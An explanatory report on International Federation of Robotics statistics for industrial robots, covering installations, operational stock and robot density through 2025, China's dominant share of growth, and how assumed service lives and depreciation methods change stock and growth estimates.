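# Installed robot stock statistics and their use in calibrating growth models

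## What do the terms installation, operational stock and robot density mean?

Industrial robots are programmable machines, typically jointed arms, that weld, paint, assemble and move parts in factories. Almost every published figure for how many exist originates with one trade association, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which publishes a yearly report called *World Robotics*. The press release for the 2026 edition, IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, put the number in use at the end of 2025 at five million. Most discussion of such figures uses three quantities. Installations are the new robots that factories put into use during a year. The operational stock is the number in use at the end of that year. Robot density is the operational stock per 10,000 manufacturing workers.

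Economists who model growth want these numbers because a robot is capital that can take over a worker's task. *Tracking the Rise of Robots* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2022) describes the IFR's database as the most important quantitative source on how widely firms have adopted robots. Forecasters want the numbers because any future acceleration would have to be measured against the past growth of the stock.

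### Who does the counting, and when

The IFR is a non-profit body founded in 1987. It has over 90 members from more than 20 countries, including robot makers, national industry associations and research institutes, and one of its stated aims is to promote the robotics industry worldwide. Its statistical department works from the Frankfurt offices of VDMA, the German mechanical engineering association. Its annual data go back to 1993.

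Müller (2025), who directs the IFR's statistical department, writes in *World Robotics 2025* that the statistics are primarily meant to inform the robotics industry about itself. Jurkat and colleagues warn researchers that academic use has always come second. This accounts for some features that look odd to an economist, such as the much finer detail on car and electronics factories, which buy the most robots, than on other factories.

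Most large robot makers send their figures directly to the IFR's statistical department. They fill in two questionnaires about the same robots, one splitting the year's installations by country and application (such as welding or packaging) and the other by country and customer industry. The department can then check that the totals agree for each country and robot type. The IFR's constitution requires members to report, while other suppliers are only invited to.

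National associations provide a separate stream of data. The Japan Robot Association (JARA) sends consolidated figures for Japanese companies' worldwide shipments, which matter because many large robot makers are Japanese. The Association for Advancing Automation (A3) covers North America. The Chinese Robot Industry Alliance (CRIA) has reported Chinese suppliers' domestic installations since 2013, though legal restrictions limit it to its members' figures. Seven more associations, from five European countries, South Korea and Taiwan, also contribute. The IFR removes robots that appear in both streams, then uses the association data to check the suppliers' reports and to fill in for companies that sent none.

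IFR staff usually collect data from the beginning of January until around May, and the federation publishes the headline numbers in late September. It released *World Robotics 2026*, with the figures for 2025, on 24 September 2026. The year in the title is therefore one later than the year of the data, and in August 2026 the latest available robot stock was the count for December 2024, about twenty months old. A few national numbers come out earlier. In June 2026, IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026) gave a preliminary 38,000 installations for the United States in 2025, up 11%. By September the figure was almost 38,500, up 12%.

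The IFR tends to publish robot densities later than stocks. *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026) gave regional densities for 2024 in April 2026, more than six months after the matching stock figures. The 2025 densities came faster, in *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026), published in November 2026.

Comparisons between years should also use figures from the same edition where possible, because the department slightly revises earlier installation figures when it receives new information. This can be difficult because the version of IFR's *World Robotics 2026* that includes the database, with installations and stock from 1993 to 2025, costs €2,500. Much of the public debate probably relies on the free press releases.

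### What counts as an industrial robot

The IFR starts from an international standard, ISO 8373:2021, and departs from it in some details. Under the federation's definition, as Müller sets it out, an industrial robot is:

- automatically controlled, meaning that it runs a program and does not follow an operator's joystick;
- reprogrammable, so that a user can change its motions without altering the machine physically;
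- multipurpose, so that a user can adapt it to a different application, if need be with physical changes;
- a manipulator, which is an arrangement of segments that turn or slide relative to one another;
- programmable in at least three axes, an axis being a direction in which the robot can move or turn;
- either fixed in place or mobile, and intended for industrial automation.

A six-axis arm that welds car bodies meets every condition. It repeats a stored program, an engineer can load a new path when the next car model arrives, and the same arm can stack boxes if the factory replaces the welding torch with a gripper. The standard does not treat the tool at the end of the arm as part of the robot. The IFR counts every robot as one unit whatever its size or quality, so the welding arm and a much smaller tabletop arm each add one to the count.

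The IFR leaves "dedicated" equipment, which is designed for a special machine and controlled by it, out of its robot counts. This excludes machines that only place components on printed circuit boards, automated storage systems, handlers that pick and place finished chips, and loading devices built into machine tools. Borderline cases depend on the control system. Robots that carry silicon wafers between production steps also do specialised work, but the IFR includes them because they have their own controllers.

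Much factory machinery is not counted in the robot figures. Conveyors, elevators and weaving machines are excluded because they cannot be reprogrammed for another task or because they need a human operator. A highly automated plant can have few robots by the IFR's definition, so Jurkat and colleagues advise treating the counts as a proxy for automation in general.

Wheeled warehouse robots, which vendors sell as autonomous mobile robots, carry goods around a building under their own control. They usually have fewer than three axes and cannot manipulate anything, so the IFR classes them as service robots, meaning robots that perform useful tasks for people or equipment, even when they work inside a factory. It covers service robots in a separate survey. If a manufacturer bolts an arm onto a warehouse robot, the arm goes into the industrial statistics and the wheeled platform into the service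 statistics. This is one of several places where the two counts meet or overlap. Humanoid robots have their own survey, which the IFR (2026) ran alongside the other two in its latest round.

### Installations and the operational stock

Ideally, the statistics would count an installation when a robot starts work at the customer's site. Suppliers often know only when and where they shipped the robot, and the IFR accepts shipments as a substitute. A robot shipped in December may not start work until the next year because it is in transit, in a reseller's inventory, or with a system integrator, a firm that builds robots into complete production lines. A reseller may also export a robot without telling the producer. Delays put robots in the wrong year, and unreported exports put them in the wrong country. These errors affect the figure for a single country in a single year most, and should have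 little effect on the world total over several years.

Installations are a flow, a quantity per year. The operational stock is a level at one moment, and a simple identity connects the two:

stock this year = stock last year + installations − retirements

AgriTechTomorrow's *Industrial robotics in 2025* (2025), a trade article that relays the IFR's numbers, puts the stock at the end of 2024 at about 4.66 million. Sözcü's *Dünyada fabrikalarda çalışan robot sayısı rekor kırdı*, a Turkish newspaper's account of the 2026 edition, gives 603,000 installations in 2025 and a stock of 5.08 million at the end of that year, which are more exact values than those in the IFR's press release. Retirements in 2025 were therefore about 183,000 robots (4.66 million plus 603,000 minus 5.08 million), though rounding in the two stock figures could move that by up to 10,000 either way.

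The figure of 183,000 withdrawn robots is estimated rather than observed. For every country except Japan, where JARA calculates the stock, the IFR assumes that a robot works for 12 years and then leaves the stock immediately.

Installations in 2025 were 12.9% of the operational stock at the end of 2024 and retirements were 3.9%, so the stock grew by 9%. Annual installations grew by 11% over the year before, a figure that press coverage can easily confuse with growth in the number of robots in use.

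A stock also responds slowly to changes in the flow. If factories had installed only 300,000 robots in 2025, about half the true number, the stock would still have risen by some 117,000, or 2.5%, because new robots would still have outnumbered the old ones the IFR removed from its count. A sudden jump in installations likewise raises the stock only gradually. If installations grew by a constant percentage for longer than a robot's assumed service life, the stock would eventually grow at that rate too, but a few years of strong growth are not enough to make the two rates equal.

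### Robot density

Five million robots are hard to judge without some idea of how much manufacturing they serve. The IFR uses the number of employees as a measure of economic size and divides the stock by it:

density = 10,000 × operational stock ÷ manufacturing employment

A country with 100,000 robots and 5 million manufacturing workers has a density of 200 robots per 10,000 workers. The IFR also calculates densities for individual industries, and Our World in Data, which republishes IFR data, has a series per 1,000 employees. Readers therefore need to check the base before comparing two figures, because 200 per 10,000 is the same density as 20 per 1,000.

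The numerator of robot density is the operational stock, which assumes a 12-year robot life. The denominator comes from labour statistics compiled for other purposes by bodies including the OECD, the International Labour Organization, Eurostat, and national offices such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. These bodies do not all define manufacturing employment in the same way, and their data arrive late. Müller says that the department often has to use preliminary or estimated employment figures and correct them afterwards, which makes densities more liable to revision than the other figures. The late data are probably also why densities are published after stocks.

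Density can therefore change even when the robot stock does not. If statisticians in the country above recounted its manufacturing workforce at 8 million, its density would fall from 200 to 125, though it would still have 100,000 robots. Real changes in employment also affect density. When the stock grows by 9% while the workforce shrinks by 1%, density rises by about 10%, and part of that rise comes from the smaller workforce.

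The IFR does not publish the employment figures behind its densities, but a reader can calculate them by multiplying the operational stock by 10,000 and dividing by the density. *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, a Substack post by ameliakmichael, does this for several countries. For the United States in 2023, the method gives 12.9 million manufacturing workers, which agrees with the official American payroll survey. The calculation is quick and worth doing for any density that looks surprising, since it lets the reader check the employment figure separately from the robot count.

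### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows at a compound rate when each year's percentage applies to everything that has accumulated so far, including earlier growth. A stock of 5.08 million that grows by 9% gains about 457,000 robots in the first year and about 498,000 in the second, although the percentage has not changed. After *T* years at a yearly growth rate *g*, the stock is its starting value times (1 + *g*) to the power *T*. The doubling time is the value of *T* at which that multiplier reaches 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

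doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

ln is the natural logarithm, and *g* is written as a fraction, so 9% is 0.09. At 2025's growth rate, the formula gives 0.693 ÷ 0.0862, or almost exactly eight years.

The federation's president, Jane Heffner, said at the September 2026 release that the five million robots were more than double the number seven years before. Doubling in exactly seven years requires average growth of 10.4% a year. So if her statement is right, the stock grew faster on average over those seven years than it did in 2025, and the eight-year doubling time reflects 2025's somewhat slower growth. Small differences in the growth rate change the doubling time considerably in this range. At 7% a year, two points below the 2025 rate, the stock would take more than ten years to double.

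## How many industrial robots are there, and how fast is the number growing?

About 5.08 million industrial robots were in use in 2025 and 603,000 were newly installed, both records. The stock grew by 9% in 2025, compared with an average of 11% a year since the end of 2018, when it stood at 2.44 million. Installations rose by 11% in 2025, compared with an average of about 5% a year over the same seven years. The growth rate depends on the series, the starting year and, above all, whether China is included.

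### The series since 2010

The IFR has released most of the yearly figures free in press releases and in the executive summaries of *World Robotics*. The totals up to 2018 come mainly from its *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019), and those for 2019 come from IFR (2020). The totals for 2020 to 2022 come from Müller (2023) in *World Robotics 2023*, those for 2023 from Müller (2024) in *World Robotics 2024*, and those for 2024 from Müller in the 2025 edition. The 2025 installation figure also appears in Popa (2026), *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, a news report with an IFR chart that begins at 254,000 in 2015.

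| Year | Installations | Stock at year-end | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 120,000 | – | rounded |
| 2011 | 159,000 | – | sum of regions |
| 2012 | 154,000 | – | sum of regions |
| 2013 | 178,000 | – | worked back from published growth to 2017 |
| 2014 | 213,000 | about 1.5 million | installations: sum of regions; stock: worked back from growth to 2019 |
| 2015 | 254,000 | – | rounded |
| 2016 | just over 300,000 | about 1.8 million | **revised** from 294,300; stock: 12-year rule |
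| 2017 | almost 400,000 | about 2.12 million | **revised** from 381,000; stock: worked back from 2018 growth |
| 2018 | 422,271 | 2,439,543 | first published values |
| 2019 | 373,000 | 2.7 million | first published values; later regional figures sum to 376,000 |
| 2020 | 389,000 | about 3.0 million | installations: sum of industries; stock: 12-year rule |
| 2021 | 526,144 | about 3.49 million | installations **revised** from 517,385; stock: worked back from 2022 growth |
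| 2022 | 552,946 | 3,903,633 | installations **revised** from 553,052 |
| 2023 | 541,302 | 4,281,585 | same installations in the next edition |
| 2024 | 542,076 | 4,663,698 | first published values |
| 2025 | 603,000 | 5.08 million | first published values, rounded |

The sums of regions cover Asia, Europe and the Americas. In years with a published world total, they fall 1% to 3% short of it, probably because they leave out Africa and robots with no known destination. The "12-year rule" entries use the IFR's assumed service life to estimate one year's stock from the next year's. For 2020, the calculation starts from the 2021 stock, subtracts the 526,000 robots installed in 2021, and adds back the roughly 60,000 installed in 2009 that had reached the end of their assumed life. These entries are accurate to about the nearest 100,000 robots, which is too imprecise for calculating a single year's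 growth.

The IFR first put worldwide installations in 2017 at 387,000 (*Industrial robot sales increase worldwide by 29 percent*, 2018), lowered the figure to 381,000 in the full report that autumn (IFR, 2018), and raised it to almost 400,000 a year later. Nearly all of the last change came from China, where the IFR replaced its earlier figure of 138,000 (*Foreword WR 2018 Industrial Robots*, 2018) with 156,176. As a result, China's 154,032 installations in 2018 were a 1% fall from 2017 instead of a 12% rise. Later corrections to the world total have varied widely in size. The IFR raised its first figure for 2021, 517,385, by almost 9,000 a year later, but lowered its figure for 2022 by only 106. The total for 2019 has also risen, since the later regional figures alone add up to more than the 373,000 first published.

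### Installations levelled off while the stock grew

Factories bought about 115,000 robots a year between 2005 and 2008, only 60,000 in the crisis year of 2009, and 120,000 in 2010. Installations then grew by an average of 17% a year until 2018. They fell by 12% in 2019, when car makers and electronics firms were both struggling. The IFR linked the fall to the global downturn and trade tensions. Installations recovered a little in 2020 and rose by 35% in 2021, when the pandemic had raised demand for consumer electronics.

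Installations then stayed between 526,000 and 553,000 from 2021 to 2024, growing by an average of 1% a year. Large changes in individual markets offset each other. In 2023, electronics factories installed 20% fewer robots, which Müller attributes to companies cutting their inventories back to normal, while European installations rose by 9% as suppliers worked through delayed orders. In 2024, Asian installations recovered by 5%, but Europe's fell by 8% and those in the Americas by 10%.

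During the same three years, the operational stock grew by a third, from about 3.49 million robots to 4.66 million. It grew 12% in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 9% in 2024. The stock could keep rising because the robots that the IFR was removing from its count dated from the early 2010s, when factories bought far fewer. In 2024, factories installed 542,000 robots and the IFR removed about 160,000, so the stock gained 382,000, compared with 378,000 the year before. Because installations had levelled off, the yearly gain was roughly constant, and it became a gradually smaller percentage of the growing total.

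A growing robot stock is a poor indicator of current demand. Installations in the European Union fell by 11% in 2025, yet the operational stock there passed 700,000 for the first time, according to IFR's *European Union's Industrial Robot Stock Hits Record 700,000 Units* (2026). Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, a Bulgarian article that relays Euronews, puts the stock at about 712,000, up from roughly 390,000 in 2015.

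The growth rate of installations depends strongly on the years chosen, while the growth rate of the stock depends on them much less. The first two rows of the table below are the IFR's own calculations, from its 2020 presentation and *World Robotics 2023* (2023). The other rows are calculated from the yearly series above.

| Period | Installations, average growth per year | Stock, average growth per year |
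|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | 11% | 13% |
| 2017–2022 | 7% | 13% |
| 2018–2025 | 5% | 11% |
| 2020–2025 | 9% | 11% |
| 2022–2025 | 3% | 9% |
| 2024–2025 | 11% | 9% |

Starting in 2020 instead of 2018 nearly doubles the measured growth rate of installations, because 2018 was a peak year and 2020 a weak one. Growth up to 2025 averages almost 16% a year from the 2009 low, but 11% from 2010. The 603,000 robots installed in 2025 were only 9% above the previous record, set in 2022, which is a smaller increase than the one over 2024. One good year after three flat ones could be the start of faster growth or a catch-up, and installation figures alone are not enough to tell which.

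### Almost all of the growth is in China

China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, up from 36% in 2018 and 54% in 2024. Installations in the rest of the world barely grew.

| | 2018 | 2024 | 2025 | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 154,032 | 295,045 | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 40,373 | 34,164 | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 55,240 | 44,453 | 36,219 | −19% |
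| South Korea | 37,807 | 30,596 | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | 26,723 | 26,982 | under 25,000 | −8% |
| World outside China | 268,239 | 247,031 | 249,000 | +1% |
| World | 422,271 | 542,076 | 603,000 | +11% |

Annual installations worldwide rose by about 61,000 robots in 2025, and China accounted for 59,000 of the increase. Installations in the rest of the world rose by about 2,000, though rounding in the published figures means the true increase could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 3,000. Factories outside China installed 7% fewer robots in 2025 than in 2018, while factories in China installed 2.3 times as many.

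The four other large markets were all below their 2018 level in 2025. Japan's decline was the steepest, at 34%, and moved it from second place to third, behind the United States. American installations were the third highest on record but about 2,000 below 2018. The IFR expects only slight growth in Japan and describes the Korean market as flat at around 31,000 a year since 2019.

Some smaller markets grew quickly. India installed almost 10,500 robots in 2025, about 1,400 (15%) more than in 2024, and its installations have risen by an average of 27% a year since 2020. Brazil's installations rose by 38% to almost 4,300. The federation thinks this was most likely because Chinese car makers were investing there. Both increases were small compared with the fall in Japan, which installed over 8,000 fewer robots than in 2024. Installations also fell in Italy, France, Spain and Mexico.

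The stock is less concentrated in China than installations are, because it still includes robots that other countries bought years ago. China had 2,027,190 robots in use at the end of 2024, 43% of the world's stock. Müller puts the growth of China's stock since 2019 at 21% a year, though it grew by about 15% in 2024. That year the stock grew by 5.6% in Europe, 4.2% in the Americas, 3.5% in Japan and about 4.6% in the world outside China as a whole. At the 2024 rates, China's stock would double in about five years and everyone else's in about fifteen, so the world's eight-year doubling time combines two very different growth rates.

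The trend in the world figure depends heavily on China's investment and on the accuracy of the count for China. If the IFR had missed or double-counted about 10% of China's installations in 2025, the world total would be wrong by 6%, about half of that year's growth.

### Which industries buy the robots

Car factories were the main buyers of industrial robots for decades. Electronics factories overtook them in 2020, and the two have changed places since. The metal and machinery industry, which makes metal products and industrial machines, is third, and its robot purchases have grown the fastest of the three.

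| Customer industry, world installations | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical and electronics | 142,637 | 156,920 | 125,804 | 128,899 |
| Automotive | 117,303 | 136,112 | 135,461 | 126,088 |
| Metal and machinery | 68,385 | 66,115 | 76,831 | 88,777 |
| Plastic and chemical products | 25,025 | 23,540 | 22,402 | 26,491 |
| Food | 15,381 | 15,107 | 14,685 | 20,792 |
| All others | 54,963 | 60,997 | 74,838 | 77,752 |
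| Unspecified | 102,450 | 94,155 | 91,281 | 73,277 |

The car industry installed 125,581 robots in 2018 and 126,088 in 2024, so it contributed almost nothing to the growth in annual installations. Its share of all installations fell from 30% to 23%. Electronics installations rose by 23% over the same period, though they fluctuated widely. Metal and machinery installations roughly doubled.

Part of the growth outside cars and electronics may come from better record-keeping. Suppliers do not always know or report which industry a robot goes to, and the IFR puts such robots in the "unspecified" row. The number in that row fell by about 18,000 in 2024. Metal and machinery, food, and plastic and chemical products together gained about 22,000, while the world total rose by fewer than 800. Some of those gains are probably robots that suppliers would have left unclassified a year earlier. We cannot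 tell how many from the totals alone, so growth rates for individual industries are less reliable than the rate for all industries combined.

The IFR's free release *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026) reports that in 2025 Chinese electronics factories installed 96,400 robots (+16%), car factories 78,900 (+38%), and metal and machinery firms 78,700 (+44%). Those percentages imply that annual installations rose by about 13,000, 22,000 and 24,000 robots respectively. Together, these increases account for all of China's growth in installations and nearly all of the world's.

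Installations in the rest of Chinese industry were flat overall but changed sharply in some sectors. In September 2025 the federation singled out food and textiles as new markets. IFR (2025) reported that installations in China had risen in 2024 by 86% in food and beverages, to 8,900, and by 29% in textiles, leather and apparel, to 5,700. According to Popa, food installations then fell by 37% in 2025 and textile installations by 92%, which leaves fewer than 500 robots installed in the whole Chinese textile industry that year. A few large orders or a change in how suppliers classify their customers could be the cause. One year of rapid growth in a small industry was poor evidence that robots had found a lasting new use there.

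### The share of Chinese robot makers

Chinese manufacturers now supply most of the robots that Chinese factories install. Their share of the home market had stayed around 28% for a decade, according to IFR's *Record of 4 million robots working in factories worldwide*, and then rose to 47% in 2023. In 2024 it reached 57%, the first time they outsold foreign suppliers at home. It fell to 55% in 2025, although their installations grew 15% to 195,000.

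Chinese makers' share of the Chinese market slipped in 2025 because foreign suppliers' sales rebounded. Multiplying the shares by China's totals gives foreign suppliers about 146,000 robots in 2023, 127,000 in 2024 and 159,000 in 2025. Their rise in 2025 accounted for more than half of that year's increase in China. Chinese makers' sales grew in both years, from about 130,000 to 168,000 and then to 195,000.

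Chinese suppliers' share of their home market varies a good deal by industry. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* reports that they supplied 59% of the robots going to the country's electronics factories and 85% of those going to metal and machinery firms. If both shares refer to 2024, as the overall figure beside them does, Chinese suppliers provided only about 46% of the robots going to all other industries, of which car factories are a large part. The boom in car factories in 2025 may therefore have helped foreign suppliers. But the even faster growth in metal and machinery should have helped Chinese ones, so the mix of industries probably explains only part of the change.

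## How is the operational stock estimated, and how far off could it be?

Nobody counts the robots in use. The 12-year service life that the IFR assumes for every country except Japan turns the operational stock into a sum of past installations:

stock at the end of year *t* = *I*(*t*) + *I*(*t*−1) + … + *I*(*t*−11)

The stock at the end of 2025 is the sum over 2014 to 2025 of *I*(*t*), the number of robots installed in year *t*. A robot installed in 2013 counts toward the stock at the end of 2024 but not at the end of 2025, even if it is still in use.

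The published regional stocks match this method's results almost exactly. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2022 Industrial Robots* (2022) and the 2025 edition both give yearly installations by region, rounded to the nearest thousand. Adding up the years 2013 to 2024 gives 822,000 robots for Europe and 542,000 for the Americas. Müller reports stocks of 821,384 and 542,464 for the end of 2024. The 2025 edition gives two world totals for that date, 4,663,698 in its executive summary and 4,663,773 in its foreword (Scheuter, 2025). The difference of 75 robots does not matter because the assumption behind both totals could make them wrong by hundreds of thousands.

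JARA calculates Japan's stock, which once had a large influence on the world total. In 2004 Japan had 356,483 of the world's 847,764 robots, or 42%, according to *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005), a press release from UNECE, the United Nations commission that then published the statistics with the IFR. Some of Japan's robots were dedicated machines that other countries didn't count. Japan stopped adding such machines to its stock after 2000, but Jurkat and colleagues note that the old ones stayed in it until they were fully written off. By 2024 Japan's share had fallen to 10%, so a 20% error in its figure would now change the world total by 2%.

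### The evidence for a 12-year life

The IFR's only direct evidence of service life is a pilot study from 2000, in which it and UNECE asked some major manufacturers how long their robots lasted. The answers suggested that 12 years might be too conservative and that the average was closer to 15. The study is limited because robots that had reached the end of a 12- or 15-year life by 2000 dated from the 1980s, when the machines and their buyers were different, and because manufacturers do not always learn when a customer scraps a robot.

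For some years, statisticians published the uncertainty in their stock estimates. UNECE put the 2004 stock between 848,000 and 1,120,000, assuming a 12-year service life for the lower figure and 15 years for the upper. IFR's *World Robotics 2009* (2009) gave a range of 1,036,000 to 1,300,000 for 2008. In *World Robotics 2017 Industrial Robots* (2017), the IFR still described the 12-year total as an indication of the minimum stock and said it needed further investigations before it could recalculate everything with a longer service life. It also warned that measuring the stock would become harder over time.

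Those investigations have not led to a new rule. Müller writes that comprehensively observing actual stocks is not feasible for the foreseeable future, and that the IFR will keep the 12-year sum until further notice. The press release for the 2026 edition gave a figure of five million, without a range.

Müller also mentions evidence for shorter service lives. German tax rules let car makers write off a robot over five years and mechanical engineering firms over six, and American tax law also uses five years. These periods set how quickly a firm may deduct the cost, and a fully written-off robot can keep working. Müller thinks they probably understate real service lives, partly because owners can refurbish robots. But he expects low-cost robots, a recent trend, to last less than five years.

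The pilot study suggests a service life of about 15 years, the tax schedules five or six, and the low-cost robots fewer than five. The IFR's figure of 12 years is a convention that falls within this range but matches none of the estimates. Its main advantage is that the IFR has applied it consistently for decades.

### Rebuilding the stock with other service lives

Anyone can repeat the IFR's calculation with a different service life, using the yearly world totals. The calculation here uses installation figures for 2003 to 2015 from IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2016 Industrial Robots* (2016), which gives complete world totals, whereas later editions give only regional ones. For 2016 onwards it uses the series in the previous section, with 2016 and 2017 rounded to 300,000 and 400,000. It applies the same service life to every country, including Japan.

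With a 12-year life, this gives 5.12 million robots at the end of 2025, with growth of 9.0%, compared with the IFR's 5.08 million robots. For 2024 it gives 4.70 million and growth of 8.9%, the same rate that Scheuter reports. The remaining gap of about 1% probably comes from Japan's separate figure, rounding, and later revisions to the installation series.

| Assumed service life | Stock, end of 2025 | Growth in 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
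|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 3.95 million | 11.5% | 8.9% | 6.9% | 5.4% |
| 12 years | 5.12 million | 12.3% | 9.5% | 8.9% | 9.0% |
| 15 years | 5.63 million | 11.6% | 10.1% | 10.3% | 9.4% |

The 2025 stock could be further below the 12-year estimate than above it. Assuming a 15-year service life instead of 12 raises the estimate by only 10%, while assuming 8 years lowers it by 23%. The 15-year figure was 32% above the 12-year one in 2004 and 25% above it in 2008. The gap has narrowed because factories bought far fewer robots in the early 2010s than they do now. Counting robots installed from 2011 to 2013 adds about 500,000 machines, less than one year of current installations.

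Total sales also set an upper limit on the stock. The IFR put sales from the late 1960s to the end of 2008 at more than 1.97 million robots, including Japan's dedicated machines, and factories have installed about 5.8 million since. Even if no robot had ever worn out, the stock could not be much above 7.8 million. About half of all industrial robots ever sold were installed in the last eight years.

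The growth rates differ more than one would expect from the levels. In 2022 the estimated stock grew by around 12% under all three service lives. By 2025 it was growing by about 9% with a 12-year or 15-year life, and by 5.4% with an 8-year life. At those rates the stock would double in about 8 years if robots last 12 years, and in about 13 years if they last 8. With a 12-year life, growth slowed until 2024 and then steadied, which could look like the end of a slowdown, but with an 8-year life growth fell every year.

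The reason is the number of robots leaving the count. With a fixed service life of *L* years, the growth rate is:

growth in year *t* = (*I*(*t*) − *I*(*t*−*L*)) ÷ stock at the end of year *t*−1

Every version of the estimate adds the same 603,000 robots installed in 2025, but the assumed service life determines how many older robots are subtracted. A 12-year life subtracts the 178,000 installed in 2013. An 8-year life subtracts the 400,000 installed in the boom year of 2017, so the net gain is less than half as large as with a 12-year life. A 15-year life subtracts only the 121,000 installed in 2010.

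If installations had grown by the same percentage every year, the choice of service life would change the level of the stock but not its growth rate, because every term in the sum would grow at that percentage. The growth rate depends on the service life because installations go through booms and slumps, and averaging over several years reduces this effect. Between 2018 and 2025 the rebuilt stock grew by an average of 9.4% a year with an 8-year life, 10.7% with 12 years and 10.3% with 15. A seven-year average is therefore a much safer basis for a growth estimate than the rate for 2025 alone. The claim that the stock more than doubled in those seven years holds only with the 12-year life, which gives a factor of 2.04, compared with 1.98 for 15 years and 1.88 for 8.

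Where installations are no longer rising, the service life can determine whether the stock is growing at all. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*, a Romanian article on the 2026 edition, puts the European Union's stock at 712,000 robots, or 84% of the European total. Europe's total is therefore about 848,000, some 3% more than a year earlier. The 12-year rule removed the 43,000 robots installed in 2013, so this growth implies just under 70,000 installations in 2025. If robots lasted 8 years, the 67,000 installed in 2017 would have been removed instead, and the stock would have grown by only about 0.4%. Because the 84% is rounded, the change in the 8-year case could be anywhere from a fall of about 0.4% to a rise of about 1.2%.

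Repeating the exercise for a small country is harder because the IFR hides any figure based on fewer than four reporting companies, to protect its members' data. It may show zero installations or move the robots to a wider group of countries. Jurkat and colleagues point out that the IFR does not alter the stocks in the same way, so a country's stock can rise in a year with no published installations.

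### Gradual retirement and constant depreciation

Real machines do not all fail at the same age. Some robots leave after six years because a car model ends and its production line goes with it, while others are still stacking boxes after twenty. Statisticians describe this with a survival curve, which gives the share *s*(*a*) of robots still in use *a* years after installation:

stock at the end of year *t* = *s*(0)·*I*(*t*) + *s*(1)·*I*(*t*−1) + *s*(2)·*I*(*t*−2) + …

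The IFR's rule is the special case in which *s* is 1 for the first 12 terms and 0 for the rest. Economists call this pattern "one-hoss shay" depreciation, after a carriage in a nineteenth-century poem that ran perfectly until the day it fell apart.

Suppose instead that one-thirteenth of each year's robots leave after 6 years, another thirteenth after 7, and so on until the last thirteenth leave after 18. The average life is still 12 years, but the stock at the end of 2025 is 4.89 million, about 5% below the figure from the sudden cut-off, and growth in 2025 is 8.5%. The stock is lower because the market has grown, so more robots leave early from the large purchases of 2017 to 2019 than survive past their twelfth year from the small purchases before 2014. No survey has established how retirements are actually distributed, so the range of 6 to 18 years is only an illustration, but any similar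 spread around 12 years would also lower the estimate.

Growth economists usually assume that a constant share of the stock disappears each year. Jurkat and colleagues list rates of 5%, 10% and 15% from this literature, and 10% is a common choice. The method, called perpetual inventory, starts from a known stock and rolls it forward:

stock(*t*) = (1 − *δ*) × stock(*t*−1) + *I*(*t*)

A depreciation rate *δ*, written as a fraction, implies a survival curve in which the share of robots still in use at age *a* is *s*(*a*) = (1 − *δ*)ᵃ. The average life is 1 ÷ *δ* years, so a rate of 10% means 10 years. Starting from the IFR's 1,036,000 robots at the end of 2008 and adding each year's installations gives the following results.

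| Method | Average life | Stock, end of 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-year cut-off | 12 years | 5.12 million | 9.0% |
| Gradual retirement, 6 to 18 years | 12 years | 4.89 million | 8.5% |
| Constant 5% a year | 20 years | 4.89 million | 8.4% |
| Constant 8.3% a year | 12 years | 4.03 million | 7.8% |
| Constant 10% a year | 10 years | 3.69 million | 7.6% |
| Constant 15% a year | 6.7 years | 2.92 million | 7.1% |

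A depreciation rate of 8.3% gives the same average life as the IFR's rule but a stock more than a million robots smaller, because the two methods spread retirements differently over time. Constant depreciation starts removing robots in their first year, so it cuts into the large purchases of recent years. This describes physical machines poorly, because few factories scrap a tenth of their robots within a year of buying them. It makes more sense as a description of value. A five-year-old robot may do the same work as a new one but be worth much less, because it has fewer working years left. A stock calculated at 10% is therefore better read as a measure of robot capital than as an estimate of how many robots are in use, and published figures of 3.7 million and 5.1 million may be based on the same installations.

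One practical advantage of constant depreciation is that a boom or slump in installations does not cause a second swing in the stock's growth years later. Under the 12-year rule, the 2009 financial crisis raised growth in 2021, because the IFR removed only the 60,000 robots installed in 2009. The rebuilt stock grew by 15% in 2021, but would have grown by about 13% if factories had bought as many robots in 2009 as in 2008. The opposite will happen in 2029, when all 400,000 robots installed in 2017 leave the official count, more than twice as many as left in 2025.

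Rearranging the perpetual inventory equation gives the depreciation rate hidden in the official stock:

*δ*(*t*) = 1 − (stock(*t*) − *I*(*t*)) ÷ stock(*t*−1)

Jurkat and colleagues calculated this rate for the world stock from 1993 to 2019. It averaged 6.9% a year and ranged from 4.6% to 9.8%. For single countries it ranged from zero, where the oldest robots were not yet 12 years old, to 100%. They found that, of the three constant rates, 5% reproduced the IFR's world stock most closely. The 2025 rate of about 4% is lower than in any year they studied, so part of the official stock's 9% growth is temporary.

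### Idle robots, second-hand robots and cheap robots

A fixed service life also keeps robots in the official stock after their plant closes. If a plant closes after five years, its robots are counted for another seven. The former Soviet Union was an extreme case. According to the IFR, its early figures for the region came from the end of the 1980s and the early 1990s, before the economy changed. It later suspected that factories had taken a large share of those robots out of operation and that some had probably never worked. It kept revising the number downwards and stopped counting the old robots in 2007. UNECE's table lists exactly 5,000 robots in Russia for both 2003 and 2004, an estimate that hardly depended on the 9 and 24 robots installed there in those years.

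The Soviet collapse was exceptional, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever demand drops. A robot on a production line that has stood still for a year counts as operational, because the calculation doesn't include data on use. Idle robots probably matter most after a boom, when the newest and largest purchases are also the most exposed to a fall in orders. The IFR's data can't show what share of robots is idle, because the federation surveys suppliers, not the factories that own the robots.

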